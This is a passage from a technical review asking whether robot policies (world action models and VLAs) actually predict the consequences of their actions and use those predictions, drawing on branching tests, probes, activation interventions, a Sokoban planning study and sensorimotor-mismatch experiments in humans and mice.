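In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used branching in this way with Cosmos Policy, a WAM that outputs an action chunk, images of the predicted future and an estimate of how well the task will go. At 48 moments in simulated kitchen tasks, they sampled 16 chunks, executed each from the same restored state and let the policy finish the task. A randomly chosen chunk succeeded 68.9% of the time. Picking a successful chunk whenever there was one would have raised this to 79.2%. Three ways of scoring the predicted futures did no better than random choice.

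The ten-point gain may partly reflect luck rather than an opportunity the predictions missed, because the policy starts each new chunk from random noise, which can make a continuation go well or badly. If 16 identical actions are each followed by success half the time, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Choosing that one afterwards looks like a gain of 50 points, even though the actions are identical. A network that correctly predicted the same future for all 16 would appear to have missed this gain.

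Gao and colleagues corrected for luck by running several continuations of each action, then choosing the best action using some of them and scoring it on one they had held back. They tested four WAMs (Cosmos Policy, Flex-π, Fast-WAM and Streaming-WAM) in more than 100,000 branched runs. They first followed Yuan and colleagues' procedure and reproduced a gain of 12.3 points for Cosmos Policy. With further continuations of the same actions, choosing the best action after the fact gave a gain of 10.2 points, but choosing it on three continuations and scoring it on a fourth gave a gain of only 0.9 points.

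The second figure may be too low, because three continuations are a weak basis for choosing. With 17 continuations per action on another benchmark, Gao and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 52% of Cosmos Policy's apparent gain was real. For Flex-π and Fast-WAM, the range was about a third to two thirds. The sampled actions were also very similar. After 16 steps of the kitchen tasks, they typically left the gripper within 0.15 to 0.35 cm of the same place.

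To get actions with clearly different effects, they shifted the policy's own action chunk by about 2, 5 or 10 cm along each of the robot's axes. With these shifts, 67% to 95% of the apparent gain remained on held-back continuations. The typical shift worsened results, by 7 to 14 points at the largest size, but the best shift beat the policy's own chunk by 4.5 to 16 points in most of their tests. These real differences in outcome make the shifted chunks a meaningful test of predicted outcomes.

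### Telling a predicted consequence from an encoded action

Gao and colleagues then asked whether the futures that the WAMs generate contain information about which shifted action will succeed. Only two of the four WAMs can generate a future for an action supplied to them. Of the other two, Flex-π generates its future together with its own action, and Fast-WAM generates no future when it runs.

Cosmos Policy processes the action, the future images and the value estimate as separate frames in one sequence, so a tester can put a chosen action in the action frame and have the network fill in the future frames. Gao and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's activity at the future frames to predict how often each action would succeed compared with the others from the same state. They tested the probes on states outside the probes' training data. The score is a rank correlation, where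 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking, and it excludes any success that comes from learning that one direction was good everywhere.

A probe on the future frames could succeed just by reading the action the tester had inserted. To control for this, the researchers trained another probe on the action frame, then removed the part of each probe's predictions that the other could explain.

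| Where the probe reads | Correlation with success | After adjusting for the other probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined future | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Action | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The adjusted figure for the future frames has a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.17, while the interval for the action frame includes zero. So the imagined future contained information about the outcome that a linear probe couldn't extract from the encoded action, and the action frame added little of its own. The network's value estimate was good at telling promising situations from hopeless ones, but its correlation here was only 0.01, so a network can make an accurate prediction without its value estimate reflecting it.

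Gao and colleagues also trained probes on encodings of the real images that followed each action. Averaged over the kitchen tests, the correlation was 0.15 for real futures and 0.19 for imagined ones. For Streaming-WAM, it was 0.19 for real futures and 0.16 for imagined ones, though given the uncertainty, the imagined correlation could be up to 0.09 lower than the real one, a loss of about half the signal. All these correlations are low, partly because much of what decides success happens later. On a stove task, 2 cm shifts reliably changed the success rate, but neither the real nor the imagined images from soon afterwards showed which shifts would help.

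A rival explanation is that the current scene and the direction of the shift are enough to rank the actions. If the gripper has stopped to the left of a stove knob, a shift to the right will probably help, and a probe can learn this without any image of the future. Gao and colleagues tested this explanation with a baseline that combined the direction with 16 numbers summarising the current scene. The imagined future still had a correlation of 0.13 after they removed what this baseline explained.

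The baseline did better when it had more detail about the current scene. In a related analysis, Gao and colleagues trained a selector to choose among the shifted actions whenever a separate classifier predicted that the policy's own chunk would fail. A selector that used everything in the network's imagined run improved success by 2.5 points per decision. One that used only the direction of the shift and 64 numbers about the current scene gained 1.9 points, and the difference was well within the margin of error. With 16 numbers, the gain was 1.1 points. The check that left a correlation of 0.13 used the weaker, 16-number baseline, so a stronger baseline might have left a smaller correlation. Neither kind of selector had a clear gain on tasks that were entirely new to it.

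As with Jeong and colleagues' bilinear probe, a simple rule learned from branched outcomes can do much of what a forward model does. Cosmos Policy's imagined futures may still be accurate, but success at ranking these actions is weak evidence that they are. The adjusted correlations are better evidence than the selector's gains.

In complete runs, the full selector raised success from 76.9% to 81.6% on familiar tasks, and versions trained without the test tasks raised it from 62.6% to 69.8%. Gao and colleagues added the selector to the policy from outside and trained it on real outcomes, so the improvement doesn't show that Cosmos Policy uses its predicted futures when it runs without the selector.

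### Physical robots

A person can't return a physical robot and its surroundings to exactly the same state after each run. A cup put back on its mark will be a millimetre off, and the motors will be slightly warmer. *Kairos* proposes executing alternative actions on robots from "matched or carefully reset" states, and Gao and colleagues expect repeated resets to approximate their method, with some added noise.

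That noise can make a good model look bad. Suppose a nudge moves a cup 10 mm further, and imperfect resets make the cup's final position vary with a standard deviation of 5 mm. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 7 mm. If a tester calculated AP from single pairs of runs, a perfect forward model would score about 0.54, close to the 0.6 scored by the model that predicted less than half of the true effect. Averaging 25 pairs before comparing would lower the perfect model's score to about 0.11, but would take 50 runs for one state and one nudge.

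*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), a study of whether a policy's memory guides its actions, shows how large the variation can be. A two-armed robot started each run after a controlled reset. Recomputing the policy's outputs from saved inputs always gave exactly the same actions, but when the robot repeated a run with an identical opening, it didn't reliably go in the same direction afterwards. Changing the policy's random seed altered the commanded joint positions about nine times as much as swapping the contents of its memory did. A tester who compares actions on a robot should therefore at least keep the seed fixed.

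Larger nudges would also help, because their effects are easier to distinguish from the noise of resetting. In Gaggar and colleagues' simulations, making the nudge ten times larger hardly changed the scores. On Push, for example, the expert-trained model's AP after five steps fell from 0.73 to 0.69. If the same holds on hardware, a tester could use movements of several centimetres and need far fewer repetitions. The random-noise method described earlier needs no resets, but it measures an action's average effect over many similar scenes and cannot show the outcomes of two actions in the same scene.

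## Testing whether the policy uses its predictions to choose actions

A policy can accurately predict the outcome of every alternative action without using those predictions to choose what the robot does. To find out whether it uses them, a tester has to change the predictions and see whether the robot behaves differently.

Suppose a network's hidden state holds the distance $x$ from the gripper to a cup and a correct prediction $p$ of how far the cup will slide, which is less for heavy cups. The movement command depends only on the distance, $a = x + 3$, so the robot moves 5 cm when the gripper is 2 cm from the cup. A probe recovers $p$ perfectly, but the robot would still move 5 cm if the tester set $p$ to zero.

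Large networks probably contain a lot of information they don't use. Most robot policies are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, so what an early layer computed often stays readable even if no later layer uses it. In a WAM, training also rewards the network for predicting future images, whether or not the predictions improve its actions.

### Four ways to change the hidden activity

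Ablation removes information. To erase what a probe reads along a direction $w$ of length 1, the tester subtracts the part of the activity $h$ that lies in that direction:

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w.$$

She can also set a whole layer to zero, but the damage is hard to interpret. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that zeroing any single layer of X-VLA, a one-billion-parameter policy, cut its success rate from 88–99% to 0%. Evidently X-VLA needs every layer to function, but this doesn't show what any layer predicts.

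Corruption, which mixes the activity with noise or rearranges it, has a milder form of the same problem. The robot may fail because the activity has become unusual, even if the network never used the prediction.

Steering adds a vector, usually the probe's own direction, to push the encoded prediction towards a chosen value:

$$h' = h + \alpha w.$$

The tester can now say in advance how the behaviour should change. However, the probe's direction may overlap with that of another variable. If heavy cups stood closer to the gripper in the recordings, $x$ and $p$ would tend to rise together, and a probe for $p$ might put a weight of 0.9 on $p$ and 0.3 on $x$. Adding that vector raises $x$ by 0.3 and lengthens the movement by 0.3 cm, although the command ignores $p$. A random vector of the same size controls for general disturbance but wouldn't catch this error, so the tester would also have to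 check that the probe's vector does not change the encoded distance.

Interchange, also called activation patching, copies activity from one run (the donor) into another. The copied activity is at least activity that the network produces by itself. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) scores the result by comparing the original trajectory $\tau_o$, the trajectory after patching $\tau_{\text{patch}}$, and a reference trajectory $\tau_{\text{ref}}$ produced by asking for a different object in the same scene.

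$$E = \frac{\langle \tau_{\text{patch}} - \tau_o,\ \tau_{\text{ref}} - \tau_o\rangle}{\lVert \tau_{\text{ref}} - \tau_o\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the copy redirected the arm all the way to the reference, while a large movement at right angles to the reference scores 0. In $\pi_{0.5}$, copying what the action expert receives from three adjacent layers of the vision-language part gave a score above 0.7. Versions of another policy, MolmoBot, trained with only three of the 36 connections from the vision-language part to the action expert succeeded about as often as the original (46.7% against 46.9%).

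Interchange copies everything the activity contains, including any command. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* overwrote the activity at all 50 action positions in two late layers of $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert with activity from a donor task, and the robot followed the donor task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a physical arm, the researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the donor run. In all 50 runs the gripper went to the old position, and it closed even if nothing was there. The copied activity controls the arm, but it behaves like a recorded movement and gives no sign of a prediction about the object. A test for prediction has to change the expected outcome without also copying the command.

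### A Sokoban agent that follows an edited plan

The fullest example of such a test comes from outside robotics, in the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps, with no built-in model of the rules. The agent's network has three recurrent layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the eight-by-eight board.

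They first used one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each probe could also predict "never". The smallest probes were given only the 32 numbers for the square, but they did far better than probes given the contents of the board at that square or in the three-by-three patch around it.

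Next, Bush and colleagues tracked how the probes' outputs changed while the network ran. Drawn as arrows on the board, the outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and in some levels a longer route replaced a short one that wouldn't have worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, giving the network 15 extra passes, the probes became more accurate over those passes. Much of this evidence consists of selected examples, but the rise in accuracy is an average over 1,000 episodes.

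Finally, they edited the agent's plan in levels designed with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the vector for the direction that leads along the long route at that route's start. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels in which the agent chose its own path and 200 in which it chose a path for a box, and repeated everything with random vectors of similar size.

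| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's path, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors sent the agent along its long path about 30% of the time, though the rate varied widely between sets of vectors. Disturbing the squares of the short route is therefore sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it, and without this control the 56.2% for boxes in layer 1 would look like stronger evidence than it is. The results for layer 3 leave little doubt that the agent acts on the information the probes decode.

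It is less certain whether the probes read a prediction of what actions do. Both labels describe what the agent will do in the rest of the episode, so the probes decode an on-policy forecast. A pushed box also moves one square in the same direction as the agent, so the effect of a push is nearly the same as the command, as on the rail. The abandoned routes are better evidence that the network works out consequences, since it would have to represent in some form that a wall or another box makes a route fail. The interventions showed that the agent carries out the plan it represents, but they didn't test whether the network works out consequences.

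### Corrupting the future that a robot policy generates

In a WAM, a tester can edit the generated future directly. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, with two designs in which the action-generating part can read the future frames while the model is still refining them. In one intervention, they mixed each of the two encoded future frames with noise, up to a strength of 0.5, while preserving the frame's average and variance. In the other, they swapped the two frames. They kept the current image the same in both.

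The tests under familiar conditions used RoboCasa-GR1, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot. Those under shifted conditions used LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting, camera position, object layout and other features of the LIBERO tasks.

| Strongest intervention | Change in actions | Fall in success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, either benchmark | under 1% | not substantial |
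| Order reversed, familiar conditions | 2.3–2.4% | 6.1–11.1% |
| Order reversed, shifted conditions | 12.8–14.4% | 24.2–32.4% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that generated futures affect actions mainly through their order in time, and their exact content matters little. The reversal shows that the action-generating part reads the future frames, since nothing else changed. The contrast between familiar and shifted conditions is less certain, because the two benchmarks also differ in their robots and tasks.

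### Policies that run without a generated future

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast-WAM* that leaving out the future frames did almost no harm. Their model learns to predict video during training, but its action-generating part never has access to the future frames, and the model doesn't generate them at run time. On RoboTwin it succeeded in 91.8% of trials, compared with 90.6% for a version that generated frames and actions together and 91.3% for one that generated the frames first. Without the video training, success fell to 83.8%. On a real towel-folding task, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Yuan, Dong and colleagues suggest that video prediction helps mainly by improving what the network learns.

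However, their benchmarks closely matched the training data. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same video model, training data and budget, and also tested the policies in less familiar settings.

| Success rate (%) | Actions can read the future frames | No future frames |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO, as in training | 97.75 | 96.85 |
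| LIBERO-Plus | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| LIBERO with 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| New tasks, seen only in video without actions | 69.90 | 5.90 |

*iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap after training on DROID's real-robot recordings. On simulated tasks that were new to the policies, a model that generated the future before choosing actions succeeded in 96.7% of trials, compared with 9.2% for Fast-WAM. On a physical robot, the figures were 80.0% and 13.3%. Tang and colleagues' comparison of designs fits this pattern. Conditioning actions on the predicted future raised success on LIBERO-Plus by about 15 to 16% and lowered it on RoboCasa-GR1 by 2 to 4%.

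So the future frames help in unfamiliar conditions even when they show nothing recognisable. A WAM starts with pure noise in the positions reserved for the future and refines it over ten passes. Zhou and colleagues ran the video part of a trained model only once, while those positions still contained only noise. On one section of LIBERO, this single pass beat the model without future positions by 8 to 90 points, depending on the setting. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points. The benefit must come from activity that the video part computes at those positions before any recognisable image exists. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a policy on the same principle in *Foresight Without Seeing*. Giving its action-generating part access to this activity raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 53.6% to 58.5%, and adding a training signal about how the scene changes between frames raised it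 to 76.7%.

That activity may contain a prediction of the coming scene, which probes could test for. Or it may just give the action-generating part better access to what the video model has already learned about objects and movement.

### Why reversing the future may do harm

The reversed frames may have hurt Tang and colleagues' policies only because they were unfamiliar, since later frames never come first in training. Models of this kind do learn to handle noise. In the matched models that Zhou and colleagues trained, the action-generating part reads future frames at every level of noise. A policy with similar training could be expected to tolerate more noise, and at a strength of 0.5 the frames may still show where the cup is. The two interventions could therefore differ in effect because one is more familiar to the policy, not because frame order or content plays a special part.

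Zhou and colleagues' results show how large such an effect can be. They trained versions of their model with zeros or learned vectors in the future positions instead of noise. None of these fillers contains information about the future, and each model had trained with its own filler. Yet success under changed conditions was 87.5% with noise, 65.3% with zeros and 59.8% with learned vectors. They attribute the losses to the difference from the video model's original training, in which those positions always contained noise. The losses are about as large as the ones Tang and colleagues caused by reversing the frames.

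As a control, a tester could reverse the frames at moments when almost nothing in the scene is moving, where the order contains little information. If the actions still changed a lot, the unfamiliar format would be the cause. A tester could also measure the direction of the change. Reversed frames of a gripper approaching a cup look like a gripper backing away from it, so a policy that follows the frames should move the gripper away too. Tang and colleagues report how much the actions changed, and a score like $E$, with a retreating movement as the reference, would show whether they changed in that direction.

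### A goal or a predicted effect

Even if the policy does follow the frames, they may not be a prediction of what its action will do. Yuan, Dong and colleagues write the usual WAM procedure as

$$p(a \mid o, \ell) = \int p(v \mid o, \ell)\; p(a \mid o, \ell, v)\, dv,$$

where $v$ is the future video. No action exists when the model generates this video, so the future can serve as a goal: a picture of the task going well, which the action-generating part tries to bring about. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) makes this role explicit by calling its predicted sequence "future intentions".

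Several results fit this reading. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, Fast-WAM sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction, as one would expect if the missing predicted future had been indicating which object to pick up. They conclude that a policy needs enough information to identify which possible future is relevant, but doesn't need a precise image of it. Tang and colleagues found that adding video prediction from the observation and instruction raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 77.96% to 81.22%, while adding a forward-model objective, which takes the action as an input, helped only marginally. If these policies benefited mainly from knowing what their actions do, the forward-model objective should have helped more, although Tang and colleagues suggest that it may also be easier to satisfy with shortcuts in a small dataset.

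A policy that treats its predicted future as a goal still has to match movements to the changes they cause. But it could do this with a learned mapping from pairs of images to the demonstrators' usual commands, without being able to predict the result of any other command.

One intervention would separate the two readings because they imply opposite changes in movement. In the earlier example, the gripper is 2 cm to the left of a cup and the instruction is to push the cup onto a mark 3 cm to its right, so the correct command is 5 cm. The tester edits the generated future so that the cup ends up 1 cm past the mark. If the future is a goal, the policy will move 6 cm to reach it. If the future is the predicted effect of the planned push, the policy should correct for the 1 cm overshoot and move 4 cm.

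The edited future has to look ordinary so that it isn't an unfamiliar input to the policy. The tester can make one in a simulator by restoring the state, making the table more slippery, executing the same 5 cm push and recording the cup as it slides too far. She then encodes those frames and substitutes them for the generated ones at every refinement step, so that later steps don't overwrite the edit. Because the frames show a different outcome of the same command, the edit changes the outcome without also introducing a different command.

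A movement of 4 cm would be good evidence that the policy uses the future as a predicted effect, while 5 cm would suggest that it doesn't use the frames in this scene. To establish the full fourth hypothesis, the tester would also have to use same-state branching to show that the prediction depends correctly on the action. If a model passed that check and chose between two candidate pushes by their predicted outcomes, swapping the two predictions should reverse its choice.

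None of the WAM studies above ran this test. The Sokoban interventions come closest. When Bush and colleagues edited the network to represent a box taking the longer route, the agent pushed the box along that route, which favours the goal reading for that agent.

### Information that is present without controlling the action

VLAs don't generate a future, so the published interventions on them concern other kinds of information. *Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) examined the previous camera image in policies that receive it along with the current one. A policy needs some usable record of the past to notice that a movement had an unexpected result, so the study is relevant to any test that alters sensory feedback.

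Liao and Cao used 250 pairs of successive images from real-robot recordings, each with its instruction, and compared the outputs of frozen networks without running a robot. In Octo-Small, a policy with 27 million parameters, a linear probe recovered the previous scene with an $R^2$ of up to about 0.39. They then removed the part of the previous scene that a probe could predict from the current image. The best $R^2$ for the remainder was 0.019 across 81 versions of the probe. It was 0.015 for the larger Octo-Base and −0.011 for CronusVLA, a policy of a different design. Almost everything the probes had recovered about the previous scene could therefore also be predicted from the current image.

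One experiment tested whether Octo-Small used the previous image by replacing the activity at that image's positions with activity from another episode and measuring how far the action moved. The network's action generator is random, so the action can change even when the activity is replaced with itself, and this change was subtracted from the result. The experiment was run both with the current image intact and with it blacked out.

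| Layer | Change in action, current image intact | Current image blacked out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.361 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 11 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The difference between the columns shows that Octo relies on the past more when the current image is missing. But replacing the past also moved its action when the current image was intact, by 0.356 at layer 0, so Liao and Cao's conclusion that Octo uses the past only as a fallback, when it has little information about the present, is too strong. CronusVLA, by contrast, relied on the past less when the current image was missing (0.036, against 0.050 when it was intact).

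The lower rows show that a probe at the last layer could still recover the previous scene with an $R^2$ above 0.30, but replacing the activity there had no effect on the action. The positions that produce the action may already have collected what they needed in earlier layers, so the policy no longer uses the copy that remains. When Liao and Cao instead blocked those positions from accessing the previous image, the extra effect of blacking out the current image also fell between layers 4 and 6, from 0.137 to 0.045. A tester who intervened only where the probe scored well might wrongly conclude that the policy never used the information.

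*Encoded but Not in Control* describes a more striking failure. The researchers kept a scene the same and changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. They tested two VLAs and two WAMs in simulation.

| Policy | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
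| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |

On physical robots, $\pi_{0.5}$ went for the new object in 10.8% of trials and GR00T in 4.2%, even though linear probes on both VLAs identified the newly named object almost perfectly. The VLAs also still responded to language. On one set of LIBERO tasks, replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut $\pi_{0.5}$'s success from 98.0% to 11.7%.

The probes' near-perfect accuracy is less surprising given that they read the positions of the instruction's own words, where the network has to do very little to keep a phrase like "BBQ sauce" readable. The researchers also used the network's attention weights to estimate how much the instruction contributes to the action. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the estimated share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO and about 1.7% on RoboTwin. They caution that these analyses don't establish what causes the failure.

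Interchange experiments suggest that the failure isn't built into this type of network. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* found that in three VLAs, including $\pi_{0.5}$, early to middle layer activity at the word for the requested object determined which object the robot reached for. Training may explain the difference. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, further training on the test tasks left the object's name readable but made the activity at the instruction's words depend more on the scene. If each scene in the training data comes with only one task, a policy can ignore the name and still succeed.

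The result for OpenVLA was less clear. In 100 examples, *STAGE* (2026) copied in layer 16 activity from runs with a different target. This moved the action by 1.135 on average, almost as far as changing the target itself did (1.290). But the new action was on average 1.344 away from the one it should have matched, slightly further than the original action was. If one treats these averages as distances between three single actions, the copied activity moved the action about 0.44 in the right direction and 1.04 at right angles to it. *STAGE* calls the experiment preliminary and interprets the result as showing that the information is readable but has a weak effect on the action.

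None of these VLA experiments changed a predicted consequence. A tester could try this in OpenVLA by building on existing probes. She could train a probe to predict how far a cup will move, steer the model's activations towards "the cup will stop short of the mark", and see whether the robot pushes further. She would need to compare the result with those from steering with a random vector and with a vector for the cup's current position, because a wrong estimate of where the cup is would also change the push. OpenVLA computes the activations at its image positions before it chooses an action, so a longer push would show only that it uses a forecast.

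## Measuring surprise when sensory feedback is altered

A tester can also change the effect of a policy's commands without altering the network. Suppose the policy commands a 5 cm movement to reach a cup, but the tester has weakened the arm's motors and the gripper moves only 3 cm. If the policy predicts feedback from its own commands, the predicted position will differ from the observed one by 2 cm. A reactive policy has no prediction to compare with the new image. It chooses its next command from that image, which shows the gripper 2 cm short of the cup.

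A network may respond strongly to images from a weak arm because they don't match the result it predicted for its command, or simply because they are unusual. To tell these apart, the tester needs a replay control, which shows the network the same images when they are no longer the unexpected result of its own command. The response should disappear in the replay if it depended on the mismatch, and remain if the images' novelty caused it.

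### Delayed and rotated self-touch

Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert tested this logic on people in *Spatio-temporal Prediction Modulates the Perception of Self-produced Stimuli* (1999). Participants moved one robot with the left hand, and a second robot copied the movement by stroking the right palm. They rated this touch as less tickly than the same kind of touch produced by the robot alone. The researchers then delayed the stroke by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or rotated its direction by 30, 60 or 90 degrees from the hand's movement. The touch became more tickly as the delay grew to 200 milliseconds and as the rotation grew to 90 degrees. On their account, the brain uses the efference copy to predict when and where the touch will come and weakens sensations that match the prediction, so it weakens the sensation of a late or rotated stroke less.

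Later experiments measured the timing more precisely. *Brief Temporal Perturbations in Somatosensory Reafference Disrupt Perceptual and Neural Attenuation* reports that self-touch felt stronger after a delay of 153 milliseconds than after one of 53 milliseconds, and that brain activity changed accordingly. People can also learn to expect a delay. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, participants judged whether an immediate touch or one delayed by 150 milliseconds was more ticklish. They chose the delayed touch less often after a period in which their movements always produced delayed touch. Kilteni and Ehrsson (2024), in *Dynamic changes in somatosensory and cerebellar activity mediate temporal recalibration of self-touch*, likewise found that self-touch was weakened less after such exposure. If delay alone made touch more ticklish, experience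 with delays should not have changed participants' judgments.

The weakening might instead happen after the touch, without any prediction. In the account Gross (2006) describes in *Self-Generated Touch*, the brain receives the full sensation and then reduces it because of other signals that arrived at about the same time. Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert tested this account in 2006 with volunteers who tapped one finger with another through a device. On some trials the tapping finger unexpectedly met nothing, but the other finger still received its tap. The tap still felt weaker, which favours prediction, because the tapping finger made no contact that a later process could have used.

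The motor command also explains only part of why self-tickling feels weaker. *Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!* describes an early experiment by Weiskrantz and colleagues in which a person's hand either moved the tickling device or was moved along with it. When the hand was moved passively, the tickle felt stronger than self-tickling but weaker than being tickled by someone else. Feedback from the moving hand evidently reduces ticklishness even without a command, so an experiment that changes both the command and the limb's movement can't show that the command causes the whole effect.

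Thomas, Yon and colleagues posed a more direct challenge in *Action Enhances Predicted Touch* (2022), finding that when people moved, a touch they expected felt stronger than one they didn't. When the researchers removed the touch on the moving finger, the usual weakening turned into strengthening. Cemeljic, Job and Kilteni (2024), however, found evidence for weakening in *Predictions of bimanual self-touch determine the temporal tuning of somatosensory perception*. Forces on the left finger felt progressively weaker as the right hand reached towards it, weakest at the moment of contact, and normal again afterwards. The effect disappeared in similar movements that gave people no reason to expect self-touch. Whether prediction weakens or strengthens a sensation is therefore still disputed, so a robot tester shouldn't assume that a predicted image produces less activity than an unpredicted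 one. She should test whether the response depends on the match between command and feedback.

### Halting a mouse's visual flow

*Sensorimotor Mismatch Signals in Primary Visual Cortex of the Behaving Mouse* (Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener, 2012) describes an experiment that altered visual feedback. A mouse ran on a ball with its head held still, and the faster it ran, the faster a pattern moved past on the screens around it. When the researchers paused the pattern for about a second at random moments while the mouse kept running, some neurons in the upper layers of its visual cortex responded strongly. The researchers also replayed the visual flow from an earlier session, including the pauses, regardless of what the mouse was doing. The pauses then produced weaker responses, although the images were the same.

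This playback was a replay control, but it didn't control for running, which strengthens many visual responses. A mouse that sees a halt during coupled running is always running, while a mouse watching a playback may be sitting still. In *Feature Selectivity Can Explain Mismatch Signals in Mouse Visual Cortex*, Muzzu and Saleem (2021) showed mice drifting stripes whose movement never depended on the animals' running. Neurons still responded strongly when the stripes suddenly stopped, and more strongly when the mouse was running. The neurons that responded were more likely to respond best to slow movement. If running amplified its response, such a neuron would look like a detector of prediction errors even though it predicted nothing.

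Vasilevskaya, Widmer, Keller and Jordan replied in 2023 by comparing the two kinds of halt directly. Halts produced much larger responses when the flow was coupled to running than when it wasn't, and the size of the difference depended on the animals' experience with the coupling. They accept that a neuron's visual preferences may contribute, but conclude that these preferences and the amplifying effect of running can't explain the whole response. Their conclusion seems better supported, though the exchange shows how easily a replay control can miss something.

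### A robot protocol with matched replays

Little of this work has carried over to machines. *Prerequisites for an Artificial Self* mentions a preliminary study by Stiehler and Hafner in which a model learned to predict the sensory consequences of touch, and notes that little research has tracked how prediction error changes over time.

A replay can be more precisely controlled with a robot than with a mouse. The tester can save every input the network received during an altered run, then feed it the same images and joint readings again, changing only a command in its record of past actions. In the replay of the weak arm, she replaces the 5 cm command with a 3 cm one, so the 3 cm movement is what the command should have produced.

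She should also run the reverse case, in which the arm moves the full 5 cm but the record shows a 3 cm command. The table gives the responses of three hypothetical networks. The first has a forward model. The second has an on-policy forecast and always expects 5 cm, because the policy usually moves that far here. The third multiplies the forecast's error by the size of the command, much as running amplifies the responses of some visual neurons.

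| Movement in the images | Command on record | Forward model | On-policy forecast | Forecast error × command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 cm | 5 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 cm | 5 cm | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 cm | 3 cm | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 cm | 3 cm | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The forward model's response rises from 0 to 2 whenever the command stops matching the movement, in either direction. The forecast's response depends only on the images. A tester who used only the short movement would mistake the third network for a forward model, because its response rises from 6 to 10 when the command no longer matches. With the full movement, its response stays at 0 whether or not the command matches.

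The same method works for other alterations:

| Alteration | What the sensors show | Commands in the matched replay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay the camera and joint readings by 150 ms | The gripper lags behind its commands | The same commands, 150 ms later |
| Halve the arm's gain | Every movement is half as long | Commands half as long |
| Fix the cup to the table | The gripper stops at the cup | Commands that stop at the cup |

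A delay of 150 milliseconds makes a gripper moving at 10 cm per second appear 1.5 cm behind its true position. The tester has to delay the joint readings along with the camera images. Otherwise the two would conflict, and a network could detect that conflict without using the command. The passive tickling result raises the same concern.

Only the fixed cup tests predictions about objects. The gripper stops too, so some of the mismatch concerns the arm, and the tester should measure the error in the part of the image that contains the cup. If a policy outputs long action chunks, the alteration must still be visible when the policy next receives an image. For example, if $\pi_{0.5}$ executes a full one-second chunk and the camera freezes for half a second in the middle of it, the network never receives a frozen image.

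Some policies cannot pass this test. OpenVLA, for example, has no record of its last command, so its inputs in the altered run and the matched replay are identical, and so is everything it computes from them. A policy that receives several past images could in principle infer its usual command in such a scene and detect that the result is unusual. But without a record of the command it actually issued, it can't distinguish a weak arm from a smaller command. Liao and Cao found that Octo encodes almost nothing about the previous image beyond what can be predicted from the current one, which suggests that some policies may be unable to make even this limited comparison.

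Recurrent policies may keep the last command in their internal memory, where a tester can't simply overwrite it. If such a policy chooses its actions partly at random, the tester can look for two runs in which it received the same images up to some moment but then issued different commands. She can then continue both runs with the same altered images.

### What a tester can record

With a WAM, the tester can measure prediction error directly, as the distance between the future the model generated and the one the camera recorded. This measure needs a matched replay as much as any other. If a WAM generates the future first and then infers the actions, the error will be large whenever those actions fail to produce that future, even if the arm and the world behave normally, because the error then reflects a poor choice of action. To measure a mismatch in the sense used here, the tester has to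 use a WAM that can generate a future for the recorded action. The tester also computes the error outside the network, so a large error doesn't show that anything in the network responds to it.

If a policy outputs only actions, surprise has to be measured indirectly. One way is to compare a probe's forecast with the next observation. But the existing probes on OpenVLA read activity that can't depend on the action, so their error would be the same in the altered run and the replay.

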